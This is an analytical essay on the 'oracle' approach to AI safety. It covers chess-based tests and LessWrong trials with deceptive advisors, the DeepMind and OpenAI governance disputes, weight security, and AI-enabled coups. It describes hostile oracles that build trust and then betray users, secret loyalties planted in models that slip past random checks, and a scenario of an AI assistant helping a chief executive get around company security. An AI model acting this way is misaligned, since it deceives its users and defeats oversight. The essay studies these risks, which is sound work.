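None of the machines in the experiments so far was built to betray its users. A superhuman oracle with aims of its own might betray them, and *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to practise for that. Armstrong, a co-author, had earlier proposed checking an oracle's answers at random.

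In one test, a player gets advice from a program that is far better at chess. Before the game, chance decides whether the program is friendly, trained to help the player win, or hostile, trained to make the player lose. The player knows the odds but not which kind of program is advising them. Hostile programs are common enough that a player would do better to ignore all advice than to follow all of it. The test examines whether a careful player can still benefit from the advice.

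The programs would learn by playing millions of games, as AlphaZero did when it taught itself chess. At first the player would also be a program, because no human could play that many games. Researchers would look for the point at which the player stops trusting the advisor. If the player stopped whenever the chance that the advisor was friendly fell below 40%, that would be worse news for people with an oracle than if it stopped only below 20%. Once the advisors were trained, humans could play too.

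A friendly advisor's job is hard because the best move may look bizarre to a human, so the advisor might have to recommend a weaker one that the player can understand. A hostile advisor can also repeat anything a friendly one says to win trust. The paper uses a game about doors to show when trust is still possible. The figures given here are invented and don't come from the paper.

The player has to open two of about a thousand doors, and the advisor recommends one before each choice. One door hides $100, another hides $10, and the rest hide nothing. A friendly advisor recommends the $100 door first. A hostile advisor could do the same to gain the player's trust, but it has no reason to, because it would be letting the player win $100 for the chance to keep them from $10. A player who finds the $100 can therefore safely trust the next recommendation.

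If there is also a trap that costs $1,000 when the player opens it second, it is well worth it for a hostile advisor to give away $100 first. Both kinds of advisor then recommend the same first door, so the player learns nothing about the advisor from finding the money. Following the second recommendation brings $10 if the advisor is friendly and costs $1,000 if it is hostile, so it is worth doing only if the chance of hostility is below about 1%.

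Checking a sample of an oracle's answers has the same weakness. A good record on small questions is reassuring as long as no later question matters much more than all the earlier ones together. That is true of questions about melting points, which are all about equally important, but not of a president's questions. A hostile machine would gain by giving excellent advice on trade for ten years if it could then decide how a nuclear crisis ended.

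Desperation also makes people follow advice they don't trust. If a prize lies behind one of 100 doors and the player has no idea which, following the advisor is worthwhile even if the advisor is 95% likely to be hostile, because a 5% chance of winning is better than the 1% chance from guessing. A player who has nearly lost a game may as well listen to anyone. Leaders who expect to lose a war might reason the same way, and could be most open to manipulation when the stakes are highest.

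### The trials

Nobody seems to have run the full test with trained programs, but in 2023 some members of LessWrong tried a version with people in all the advisory roles. LordWilmgaddark, in *Deception chess*, invited players to join. A weak player faced a chess program of medium strength, with advice from three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make the weak player lose.

*Deception Chess* describes the first game, which the player, Alex, won after about two and a half hours. At the end, Alex gave a 70% chance that aphyer, one of the liars, was the honest advisor. Alex had mostly judged the moves rather than the advisors, picking whichever suggestion seemed to lead to the best position, which was easier than finding good moves unaided.

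The details are less encouraging. Aphyer had planned to build trust with honest advice and betray Alex late in the game, but the program played so badly that the game ended too soon. Aphyer once invented a danger to the queen to talk Alex out of what looked like the best move, but the danger turned out to be real and the lie saved the game. Alex also rejected the honest advisor's sound proposal to give up a good position for a simple win, because it looked too suspicious.

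A second game paired a near beginner with stronger advisors, and the player lost. He was running short of time when one of the liars suggested capturing a rook. The honest advisor insisted this was a terrible blunder, but the player captured it at once. He also hadn't understood that there were two liars, and he sometimes misread the move notation. The organizer ran only these two games, so the difference in their results could easily be luck.

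In a related exercise, *AI debate* (2023), Richard Willis wrote the arguments of two imaginary AIs, one honest and one deceptive, about which move to play in a chess position. One reader questioned both at length, used each to check the other, and ended up trusting the deceptive one with 75% confidence. Its move turned an advantage of about two pawns into a disadvantage of the same size. The reader had not asked about the reply that refuted the move, and he concluded that he had been far too confident.

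In another of Willis's positions, the same reader first sided with the honest AI, but its explanation ran to more moves than he could follow, and he switched to the other side because the argument seemed deceptive. When the gap in skill is large enough, a true explanation can look just like a trick, so a user cautious enough to avoid being fooled will also reject much of the good advice. An oracle's owners could then be perfectly safe but get very little use from it.

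Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their test would be useless against a machine that could manipulate people into acting against their own interests. They also worry that developers who learn to outwit a chess program might believe they could handle a superintelligence.

### Leaders already rely on people they cannot check

Presidents can't verify most of what economists, generals and intelligence officers tell them. If that were a good reason to reject advice, they would have to govern without expert advice. Defenders of the oracle can reasonably ask why anyone should hold a machine to a higher standard than human experts, especially if it makes fewer mistakes.

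Much of this reply is right. Lee presumably relies on lawyers to interpret the Government Organization Act, and lawyers also tend to find arguments for what their client wants. A leader who consulted an honest oracle would sometimes avoid a disastrous policy that every human adviser had recommended.

But leaders trust their advisers partly because other experts can check the advice. A president can ask a rival general for a second opinion. An adviser who lies risks disgrace or prison, and usually has colleagues who know enough to notice. Bryson's network of accountability consists largely of such people. The president doesn't have to understand the subject, but somebody else must understand it about as well as the adviser does, and nobody would understand it as well as a superintelligent oracle.

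Human advisers are also more reliable as a group. Suppose a president asks five experts a yes-or-no question, and each has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 94% of the time. An oracle that is right 90% of the time is better than any one of the experts but worse than their majority, and asking it the same question five times adds little. Real experts went to the same universities and read the same reports, so their errors overlap and their majority would be right less than 94% of the time. An oracle that was right 99% of the time would be better than the majority even if the experts' errors were independent.

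The president would still have to know that the figure was 99%, but there is no agreed way to measure it for questions like those in TASTE. Scientist AI, with its honest probabilities and lack of goals, is partly an attempt to provide this assurance through its design, so that users need not rely on its record. If that worked, the reply would be much stronger, because the president would have better grounds for trusting the oracle than for trusting most generals.

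### When every leader asks the same oracle

A bad adviser usually misleads one government. In the original picture there is only one oracle, and many heads of state consult it.

Suppose 20 governments face the same new disease, and each has advisers who get the response wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. On average two governments will be wrong, and the chance that ten or more are wrong is about 1 in 140,000. If all 20 follow one oracle that is also wrong 10% of the time, the average is still two, but there is a 10% chance that all 20 are wrong and a 90% chance that none are.

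A shared oracle and separate advisers are equally bad when the harms stay within each country and simply add up. In an epidemic the shared oracle is worse, because with separate advisers the countries that got it right can send vaccines to the others. Governments with separate advisers can also compare results. If one closes its schools and its neighbor doesn't, the difference gives both some of the evidence that a single president lacks. Twenty governments that all follow the same advice lose that evidence. The oracle would have to be considerably better than the advisers it replaced to make up for this.

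Shared advice could help prevent wars. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about which is stronger. If the presidents of both countries asked the same oracle who would win, and both believed the answer, the weaker side would have a good reason to settle. But the oracle would be in one country and under someone's control. A president told by a rival's oracle that resistance was hopeless would want to check that answer independently.

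Bryson's remedy of asking independent models from different countries is unavailable if one laboratory has the only AGI. The laboratory could build several isolated oracles itself, as Armstrong suggested. Comparing their answers might expose a lie, but it would be less likely to catch honest mistakes, because oracles with the same makers and similar training data would tend to make the same ones. Premise 2 would be easiest to satisfy if rival owners had separate oracles, but then no single group would have sole control of AGI.

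## Whether a small group could be chosen and keep the machine to itself

Premise 3 is that a trustworthy group can be chosen and can keep the machine to itself. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI tried to arrange something like this years before either company was close to building AGI. They did not plan to limit the machine to answering questions, so their experience is evidence about the trusted few but not about oracles.

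Such a plan can fail in several ways. People may disagree about who belongs in the group. The group's rules may not stop someone powerful who wants to break them. Outsiders may build, copy or steal a similar machine. Solving one problem can also make another worse, since investors who pay for the guards and the computers usually want a say in who is in charge.

### Hassabis's secluded research center

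Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours, writes in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of the company, that Hassabis hoped early on to gather elite scientists in a secluded research center to work single-mindedly on a safe superintelligence. The idea combined the Manhattan Project's secret camp in New Mexico with the space station in *Ender's Game*, a novel in which military officers train a gifted boy to fight aliens. It "bubbled up in conversation periodically", so it seems to have been a recurring hope more than a worked-out plan. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's history, quotes his passage on the idea.

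Mallaby writes that Hassabis never belonged to the crowd that looked forward to a singularity, but shared its assumption that a "singleton" gave the best chance of safe AI. In DeepMind's early years, the word meant one project that would build AGI alone. Hidden Forces, a podcast that interviewed Mallaby, describes the hope that one safety-minded laboratory would develop AGI "on behalf of all humanity".

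The main advantage of a single project is time to investigate problems. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports Hassabis's view that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep the technology safe. A laboratory with a two-year lead could spend a year investigating a strange test result and still be first, but one with a three-month lead would fall behind, and a less careful rival might launch instead.

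A single project also makes a mistaken launch less likely. Suppose AGI is unsafe to launch, and each laboratory that builds it has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of wrongly concluding that it is safe. With one laboratory, the chance of a disastrous launch is 10%. With seven that decide independently, it is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, because one laboratory's mistake is enough. Seven is a fairly low count, since in April Fortune (2026) quoted Hassabis as saying "We're only one actor in this now", alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese laboratories.

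The calculation leaves out what laboratories learn from one another. If a rival's weaker system misbehaves in public, every other laboratory is warned. A lone project has to discover each problem itself, and it can stay wrong for longer. Around 2019, DeepMind underestimated how much AI systems would improve as developers made them larger, and OpenAI's progress exposed the mistake. If DeepMind had been alone and the mistake had been about safety, nobody else could have exposed it.

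The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. It had a wartime government's backing and a guarded site in the desert, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested its own in 1949, four years after the first American test. The scientists didn't keep control of the bomb either. Mallaby compares Hassabis with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the New Mexico laboratory. Oppenheimer "created the atom bomb, but he could not control its use", according to a line quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*.

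### The meeting at SpaceX

DeepMind started with little money for its large ambition. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article from The Economist's magazine *1843*, that it raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel. Google bought the company for $600 million in January 2014. Musk had also tried to buy it, but Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

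In August 2015, a DeepMind safety board met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, attended and heard DeepMind's plans. That December, Musk and Altman announced OpenAI, a rival laboratory that Hoffman also backed. Hassabis was furious. In Mallaby's account, he had invited the two men in good faith and they had used what they heard "to double-cross him". Mallaby writes that for believers in the singleton, the founding of OpenAI was "the Fall", a reference to the serpent bringing evil into the Garden of Eden.

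Many of OpenAI's early emails became public through a later lawsuit. The first message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* is from Altman to Musk on May 25, 2015, about three months before the SpaceX meeting. Altman thought that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The meeting therefore can't have given the two men the idea, though it may have made them more determined.

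In a June email, Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Although so few people would govern the technology, Altman wanted many to use it. He described OpenAI's mission as "individual empowerment", which he thought safer than concentrating AI in one place.

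Altman gave no method for choosing the five. All had made their careers in American technology companies, and none held public office. By November he was proposing a different board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. According to OpenAI's (2024) timeline, the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. This rule would restrict the three insiders, but they would also elect the outsiders who oversaw them.

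### Nobody trusted with sole control

Michigan Public (2026) reports that OpenAI's founders were concerned about what might happen if any one person or for-profit company controlled AI. Musk was particularly worried that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", as two of Musk's co-founders later put it, and by 2017 those co-founders had the same worry about Musk.

OpenAI realized it would need billions of dollars for computers, and the founders agreed to set up a for-profit company. By OpenAI's account, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to him that the structure under discussion could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", in a message quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk had told them he didn't want to control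 the final AGI, but they replied that the negotiations had shown otherwise, and that no structure should let him become a dictator if he chose to.

In the same email they also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motive and how it related to his political goals. Musk left the board in February 2018.

OpenAI published many of these messages while Musk was suing it, so it had an interest in making him look bad. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused him of cherry-picking from Brockman's private journal. The courts have not settled whose account is fairer. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 after two hours of deliberation, but did not rule on the merits of his complaint. Still, Sutskever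 and Brockman wrote their email when they were trying to keep working with both men, so it is good evidence that people who knew the candidates well would not trust either with sole control.

Similar disputes led to more laboratories. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, a conversation published by Mounk, Mallaby points out that Hassabis and Legg met at a lecture on safety, that OpenAI's founders meant it to be safer than DeepMind, and that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough. Musk, who had talked about his terror of AI since at least 2012, then started xAI.

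Better vetting would not solve this problem, because the more strongly people believe that AGI must be in the right hands, the more reason they have to start a rival project when they distrust the leading one. A singleton requires almost every capable founder and investor to accept the same leaders. Even the few people who met at SpaceX did not accept the same leaders.

Outsiders may know more about Hassabis than about any other candidate. When someone asked Mallaby in April 2026 whether the world could trust Hassabis, Mallaby cited his long interviews and his conversations with 100 people around Hassabis, including old friends whose children went to the same school as Hassabis's. But all those people knew Hassabis in a world where employers, investors and rivals could refuse him, so their experience is a weaker guide to how he would behave if nobody could.

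### Project Mario

Even a well-chosen group needs rules that hold when its members or funders change their minds. DeepMind first tried to secure such rules by contract. Hodson reports that before its sale to Google, DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement with the company, which put any AGI that DeepMind built under the control of an Ethics Board. One of Hodson's sources said all three founders sat on this board, but nobody published the full list of members. In a 2016 profile quoted in *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Hassabis said the names would probably come out "shortly". He also hoped to set up a similar board shared by several companies.

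The agreement depended on recognizing AGI. Anyone with the authority to declare that a system wasn't yet AGI could keep it out of the board's control. If Achiam is right that society can enter an era of AGI without fully noticing, the board might never have taken control.

DeepMind's founders also negotiated with Google to make their company more independent. Mallaby describes these talks, known as Project Mario, in an excerpt from *The Infinity Machine* published in the magazine Colossus. One proposal was a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company Alphabet, and three independent members.

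A majority on that board would be five votes, so DeepMind and Alphabet would each need to win over two of the independents. How the independents were chosen would therefore matter more than the two companies having equal seats. If Alphabet could appoint two sympathetic independents, it would have a majority from the start. If both sides had to approve every name, they might find people they both respected, or they might leave the seats empty and vote three against three.

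Independence would also cost money. DeepMind's founders planned to raise $5 billion, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion, which few people could have afforded. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, so $5 billion would have covered losses at that rate for more than 13 years, but its costs would almost certainly have risen. In July 2017, Sutskever estimated that the hardware needed for AGI would cost at most $10 billion, twice what DeepMind hoped to raise for everything.

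DeepMind's health division had meanwhile shown, on a small scale, how outside oversight can fail. Suleyman appointed an independent panel of prominent people from British health care and technology to review the division's work, and wrote in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018, DeepMind announced that Google was taking over the division, and gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. It said contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent.

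One member of the panel, Mike Bracken, had already resigned, worried that it was window-dressing. According to several of Hodson's sources, he had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who headed the panel, defended it as more radical than Bracken had expected, because its members could speak openly. Both views may be right, since the panel could criticize the company in public but could not stop its owner from reorganizing it.

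Google called off the wider talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. The options had included a partial spinout and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would instead review DeepMind's work, according to Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain. Alba and Love (2023), in *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*, described the merger as an effort to avoid falling behind.

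Google had little reason to agree to the founders' plan. It was paying for DeepMind, and the more valuable AI became, the more Google would have lost by giving up control. The founders had bargaining power mainly because their researchers might leave with them, but the researchers would still have needed someone to buy them computers.

Without an independent board, DeepMind's founders had to rely largely on personal influence, especially Hassabis's as chief executive. He left that job in August 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that he became DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the unit and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis said he wanted time to influence what was coming. His new positions may help him do that, but a promise that depends on one person's influence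 can weaken whenever that person changes jobs.

### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had much of the authority that DeepMind's founders had failed to get. It legally controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it.

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computers, offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal as a board member, also signed it. ABC News reported that Altman was back within days, after the company replaced the board that had ousted him.

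The directors had the right to remove Altman, but they couldn't run the laboratory without its staff or replace Microsoft's computers. Staff loyalty can help a leader resist a conscientious overseer as well as a greedy owner. Hodson had described employees' loyalty to Hassabis as one of DeepMind's protections against Google, but at OpenAI, employees loyal to Altman defeated the board that was supposed to restrain him.

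This is only one case, and the directors handled it badly. They gave the staff almost no explanation, and many employees held shares they hoped to sell soon. A board with better evidence, a successor ready and its own supply of computing power might have won. A group that already had AGI might need its staff much less, which would make it harder for employees to overturn a good decision or to stop a seizure of power.

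### Whether anyone could keep others out

The hope of a single project survived for some years after OpenAI was founded, but according to *Hidden Forces*, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended what was left of it. *Book review* recounts that OpenAI rushed the release because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Five months after the release, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". A rumor about a rival can start a race even if it is false, and a secret project is likely to cause such rumors because it can't disprove them without revealing what it has.

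By late 2026, the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, were only months behind the strongest public ones. The leading laboratories were somewhat further ahead than that because they also had unreleased models. A group that kept its newest model to itself could still expect outsiders to have a comparable one fairly soon, unless the model sped up the group's own research enough to widen the gap.

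Mallaby thinks it reckless to publish the weights of powerful models, because nobody can retract them afterward. He told Mounk about an attack on Mexican electoral records in which the attackers used Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic could cut them off because the model was running on its own servers. A closed group can likewise revoke access it granted by mistake, but it probably can't undo a theft of the weights.

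Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing it. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains another model on them. The Next Web reported in September 2026, in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, that three American security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale. In November, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that one American official saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

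A closed oracle would be much harder to distill. If it answered 100 questions a day, it would produce 36,500 answers a year, fewer than a popular chatbot produces in a minute, and outsiders would see few of them. But the group running it would give up the customer payments that finance today's laboratories. It would need a patron instead, and DeepMind's experience suggests that the patron would end up in control.

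Breaking in to steal the machine is more direct. In October 2026, eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* that researchers at the security company Cathedral had used AI agents to break into Anthropic's systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. Cathedral said the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic said Cathedral overstated the risk. It confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details but no model weights, source code or conversations.

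The intruders' failure to reach the weights supports premise 3, since a company can apparently protect its most valuable files better than its ordinary ones. But a secret project would have to protect its ordinary files too. Internal messages could reveal that the machine exists, and salary records could help a spy decide whom to bribe. The intruders were a security startup, which presumably has far fewer people and much less patience than a foreign intelligence service.

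Competition makes security worse. In an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez writes that laboratories aren't trying very hard to stop theft because the measures that might work would slow them down in the race. A project with no rivals could accept the delay. So a group with a long lead can most easily keep the machine to itself, but the laboratories of 2026 don't have such a lead.

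People who leave a lab can take its knowledge with them without stealing any files. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. When Hassabis changed jobs in 2026, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving to start a company with several colleagues, and one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project had already gone to a competitor. Hassabis's secluded center would have needed some way to keep its scientists for years, since the most brilliant of them would also have been the most capable of starting a rival.

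Even perfect security would not stop outsiders from making the same discovery. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that someone steals the machine, a 10% chance that an insider leaks how to build it and a 30% chance that another laboratory develops its own. These figures are invented, and the three risks are treated as independent.

| What the group can prevent | Chance of remaining the only owner for one year | For five years |
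|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 6% |
| All theft and leaks | 70% | 17% |
| All independent development | 81% | 35% |

In this example, stopping rival laboratories helps more than perfect locks and perfectly loyal staff. No private group could stop them. A government could forbid rival projects at home, but it would need treaties or threats to stop those abroad. Mallaby leans toward thinking the race was inevitable. *Book review* disagrees, noting that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have agreed to limit nuclear weapons.

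In July 2017, Musk sent his OpenAI co-founders Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's AI plans and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman replied with a plan in which OpenAI would be a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit company, and finally a "Government project", with question marks in place of a date.

Something closer to that last stage may have begun in 2026. In the interview *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (Ferriss, 2026), Mallaby says that the Trump administration realized how easily Anthropic's Mythos model could break into other people's software and "essentially requisitioned" the authority to decide who would get it and when. On his account, Anthropic kept the model off the open market but lost the power to choose its users within about a month of announcing it.

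## The danger of a small group with an obedient machine

Premise 4 is that the controlling group will not misuse the machine. Suppose the other difficulties are solved, so that the oracle answers accurately, its users understand the answers, no outsider has a copy, and the machine does whatever the group tells it. Obedience makes the premise more important, because if the machine never refuses, only the group's restraint prevents it from helping with a harmful request.

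Most recent work on this danger concerns agents. The fear is that these agents will do the jobs of soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. An oracle can't do those jobs, but it can advise its owners on how to get them done.

### Why rulers have needed other people

In 1741 the philosopher David Hume wrote that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. Even a tyrant who drove his subjects like animals, he wrote, had to win over his guards. Modern governments depend on many more people, including those who collect taxes, run power stations and pass on orders. Any of them can stall, quit or talk to a journalist.

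On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote 190 to 0 against the decree, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him by phone to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order.

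*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies the same reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed people to take part. A government funded by taxes on wages has a practical reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and it would have less reason if most of its money came from AI companies. In this account, competition alone can push people out, without anyone plotting it. But someone who did plot to seize power would find it easier in a country that no longer needed most of its citizens.

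In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture at the University of Toledo, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of American presidential power, and that AI removes those constraints. No president can read every file or supervise every official, so presidents have had to delegate to people who have their own judgment and who fear prison.

### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

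In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) identify three risk factors: AI workers loyal to an institution's leaders, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to dangerous capabilities.

Loyal AI workers are the most direct replacement for Hume's guards. If the army and the ministries are staffed with AI systems that obey the head of government, that leader no longer has to persuade anyone to carry out orders. This could happen without any hidden flaw in the systems, if they follow orders as their makers intended and keep following them when the orders become illegal. *AI-enabled power grabs*, an overview from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, considers a military leader who makes sure that military AI is loyal to him, and political leaders, elected or not, who entrench themselves by using AI to watch and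 police the opposition.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, imagines a chief executive with a very capable AI assistant that nobody monitors. The assistant helps the executive get around the company's security and plant a personal loyalty in successive generations of models. Once customers and governments depend on those models, the models help manipulate public debate and neutralize competitors through government-ordered mergers. Kastner assumes that developers have solved alignment, which makes the plot easier because a developer who can reliably give a model its intended goals can also make it serve one person's goal.

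Exclusive access matters most for a few capabilities, including designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. Cotra (2026) explains in *Could a company overpower nations?* how one company could become the only one with such capabilities, even though the leading companies are now only months apart. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same gap in time becomes a much larger gap in ability. For illustration, if the ability of the best models doubles every year, a company three months ahead has a model about 1.2 times as able as its rival's. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes its model eight times as able.

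A company in that position might keep its best AI for itself. Cotra thinks it plausible that the company could then quickly develop weapons that threatened the US military, though she says this depends on how fast AI improves. The company she describes has a vast number of AI workers rather than an oracle, but it is secretive in much the same way as the single laboratory in the original picture.

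### Advice and labor

A machine's labor gives a leader power by reducing the number of people who have to cooperate. Its advice can't do that directly, but it can help the leader choose the right people, approach them in the right order and give them the right reasons.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a seizure of power needs 500 officers, officials and technicians, that each has an independent 1% chance of refusing, and that one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that nobody refuses is then 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%.

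| What the plotters have | People needed | Chance that each refuses | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 500 | 1% | 0.7% |
| An oracle that helps them pick the most loyal people | 500 | 0.1% | 61% |
| AI workers that replace nine people in ten | 50 | 1% | 61% |
| Both | 50 | 0.1% | 95% |

In this example, choosing people ten times as reliable helps as much as needing a tenth as many. But the oracle's figure is generous, because the oracle would have to know a great deal about thousands of candidates, and 500 sufficiently loyal people would have to exist and be able to do the jobs. Rulers already had some of this advantage, since they have always tried to promote loyal officers. AI workers could eventually go well beyond the table's figure and replace all 500 people, which advice could not do.

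Refusals to take part in a coup aren't independent. A coup can survive a few of them, but it usually fails when people see others refusing and decide that it will fail. An oracle could help the plotters by predicting which refusals would spread. It might have told Yoon that the special forces would hesitate, though it might equally have told him that the plan was hopeless. An accurate adviser would presumably talk some leaders out of a coup.

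The three risk factors therefore apply to an oracle in quite different degrees.

An oracle provides no loyal workers, so it avoids most of that danger as long as it only answers questions. The main exception is software. If the owners ask for a program that monitors every official's messages for signs of disloyalty, the answer is only text, but it replaces a large secret police force once somebody runs it. A program that breaks into computers is also text that does people's work once it is run. A rule that the machine may only answer questions would therefore leave a large gap unless it also covered code.

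Secret loyalties may be more dangerous in an oracle than in an ordinary product. Suppose one member of the controlling group supervises the machine's training and gives it a hidden loyalty. The other members, the visiting scientists and the heads of state all get accurate answers, except on the few questions where a slightly wrong answer would help that member. Because there would be so few wrong answers, Armstrong's random checks would probably miss them. Millions of people use a public chatbot and can compare its answers, as South Korea's politicians did. A closed oracle has few users, and governments in particular would rarely show one another their answers.

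Scientist AI doesn't obviously solve this danger. It is designed to prevent hidden goals from arising by accident, but someone who controls the training could still plant one on purpose or replace the system.

Exclusive access is the whole purpose of the oracle model. How much the owners could do with that access depends on the capability. Strategic planning consists almost entirely of advice, so they would get the full benefit. People would still have to build and use any weapon the oracle designed, although a threat may work before they have built many. Persuasion is limited by how much the oracle can write. An oracle that answered 100 questions a day couldn't write to every American voter, but it could write a separate letter to each of the 535 members of Congress in six days.

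The oracle's owners might gain power without a coup. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* counts control over facts and knowledge as a form of power, alongside economic, political, military and technological power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and voters are content because they are getting rich, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. If twenty governments regularly took an oracle's advice, whoever controlled its answers could influence all twenty without giving an order or breaking a law.

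Governments would probably stop listening to the oracle if its advice kept favoring the same people, but its owners could still gain a lot from true, selective answers. A president who asks about three possible treaties and gets an accurate assessment of each may never learn that the oracle had found a fourth that was better for the president's country and worse for the oracle's owners.

### An estimate of 23%

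*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November 26 post also published in Forethought's newsletter, puts the overall chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

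Someone who doubts either assumption should consider this outcome less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and that alignment has a 60% chance of being solved if it does. The conditions for the estimate then hold 48% of the time, and the 23% contributes about 11 percentage points to the overall chance. The other cases are not necessarily safer, because if superintelligence arrives and nobody has solved alignment, even the machine's owners may lose control of it.

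The method is to list the ways a small group could take control and give each a probability. For these probabilities, nonplus combined direct gut estimates with a simple model based on more detailed gut estimates, and gave wide ranges. Such a model can help find guesses that contradict one another, but it adds no new evidence. The 23% is therefore mostly one person's judgment, and another careful person could reasonably arrive at a figure several times higher or lower.

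Routes that include a head of government make up most of the 23%. In one of the two likeliest, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democratic countries in AI. In the other, the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leaders add up to about 8%. That figure is low mainly because the company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could step in.

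Kastner's team guessed that, if AI doesn't take over by itself, the chance of a chief executive using it to become dictator is between 2% and 20%. The two estimates are consistent, but this is weak confirmation because the people who made them read much the same arguments. Linch, a reader who commented on Cotra's essay, also worried more about governments. Linch expected partial or full nationalization, with the executive branch deciding in detail what the leading AI systems are built to do.

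For the oracle model, each route's share matters more than the total. One of the largest routes is a company and a head of state acting together, and a laboratory that invites a head of state to consult its AGI brings those two together. The original picture included heads of state so that they would govern better. But if nonplus is right about why companies acting alone would usually fail, the consultation also weakens the best protection against the company, because the head of state, who has the power to stop the company, now benefits from it.

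The 23% includes futures in which no small group ever gets far enough ahead to try to take control, so it doesn't directly measure how likely a group with such a machine is to misuse it. If there were a 50% chance of some group getting that far ahead, the chance that such a group ends up in control would be twice as high, at 46%. The risk from an oracle could be lower, because the estimate also covers machines that do more than answer questions, and an oracle's owners would still need many people to help them. Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for an oracle.

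### Too few people to notice

This section has so far assumed that the machine is obedient. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo argues that the secrecy needed to keep a machine under the control of a few people also makes it harder to find out whether it is obedient.

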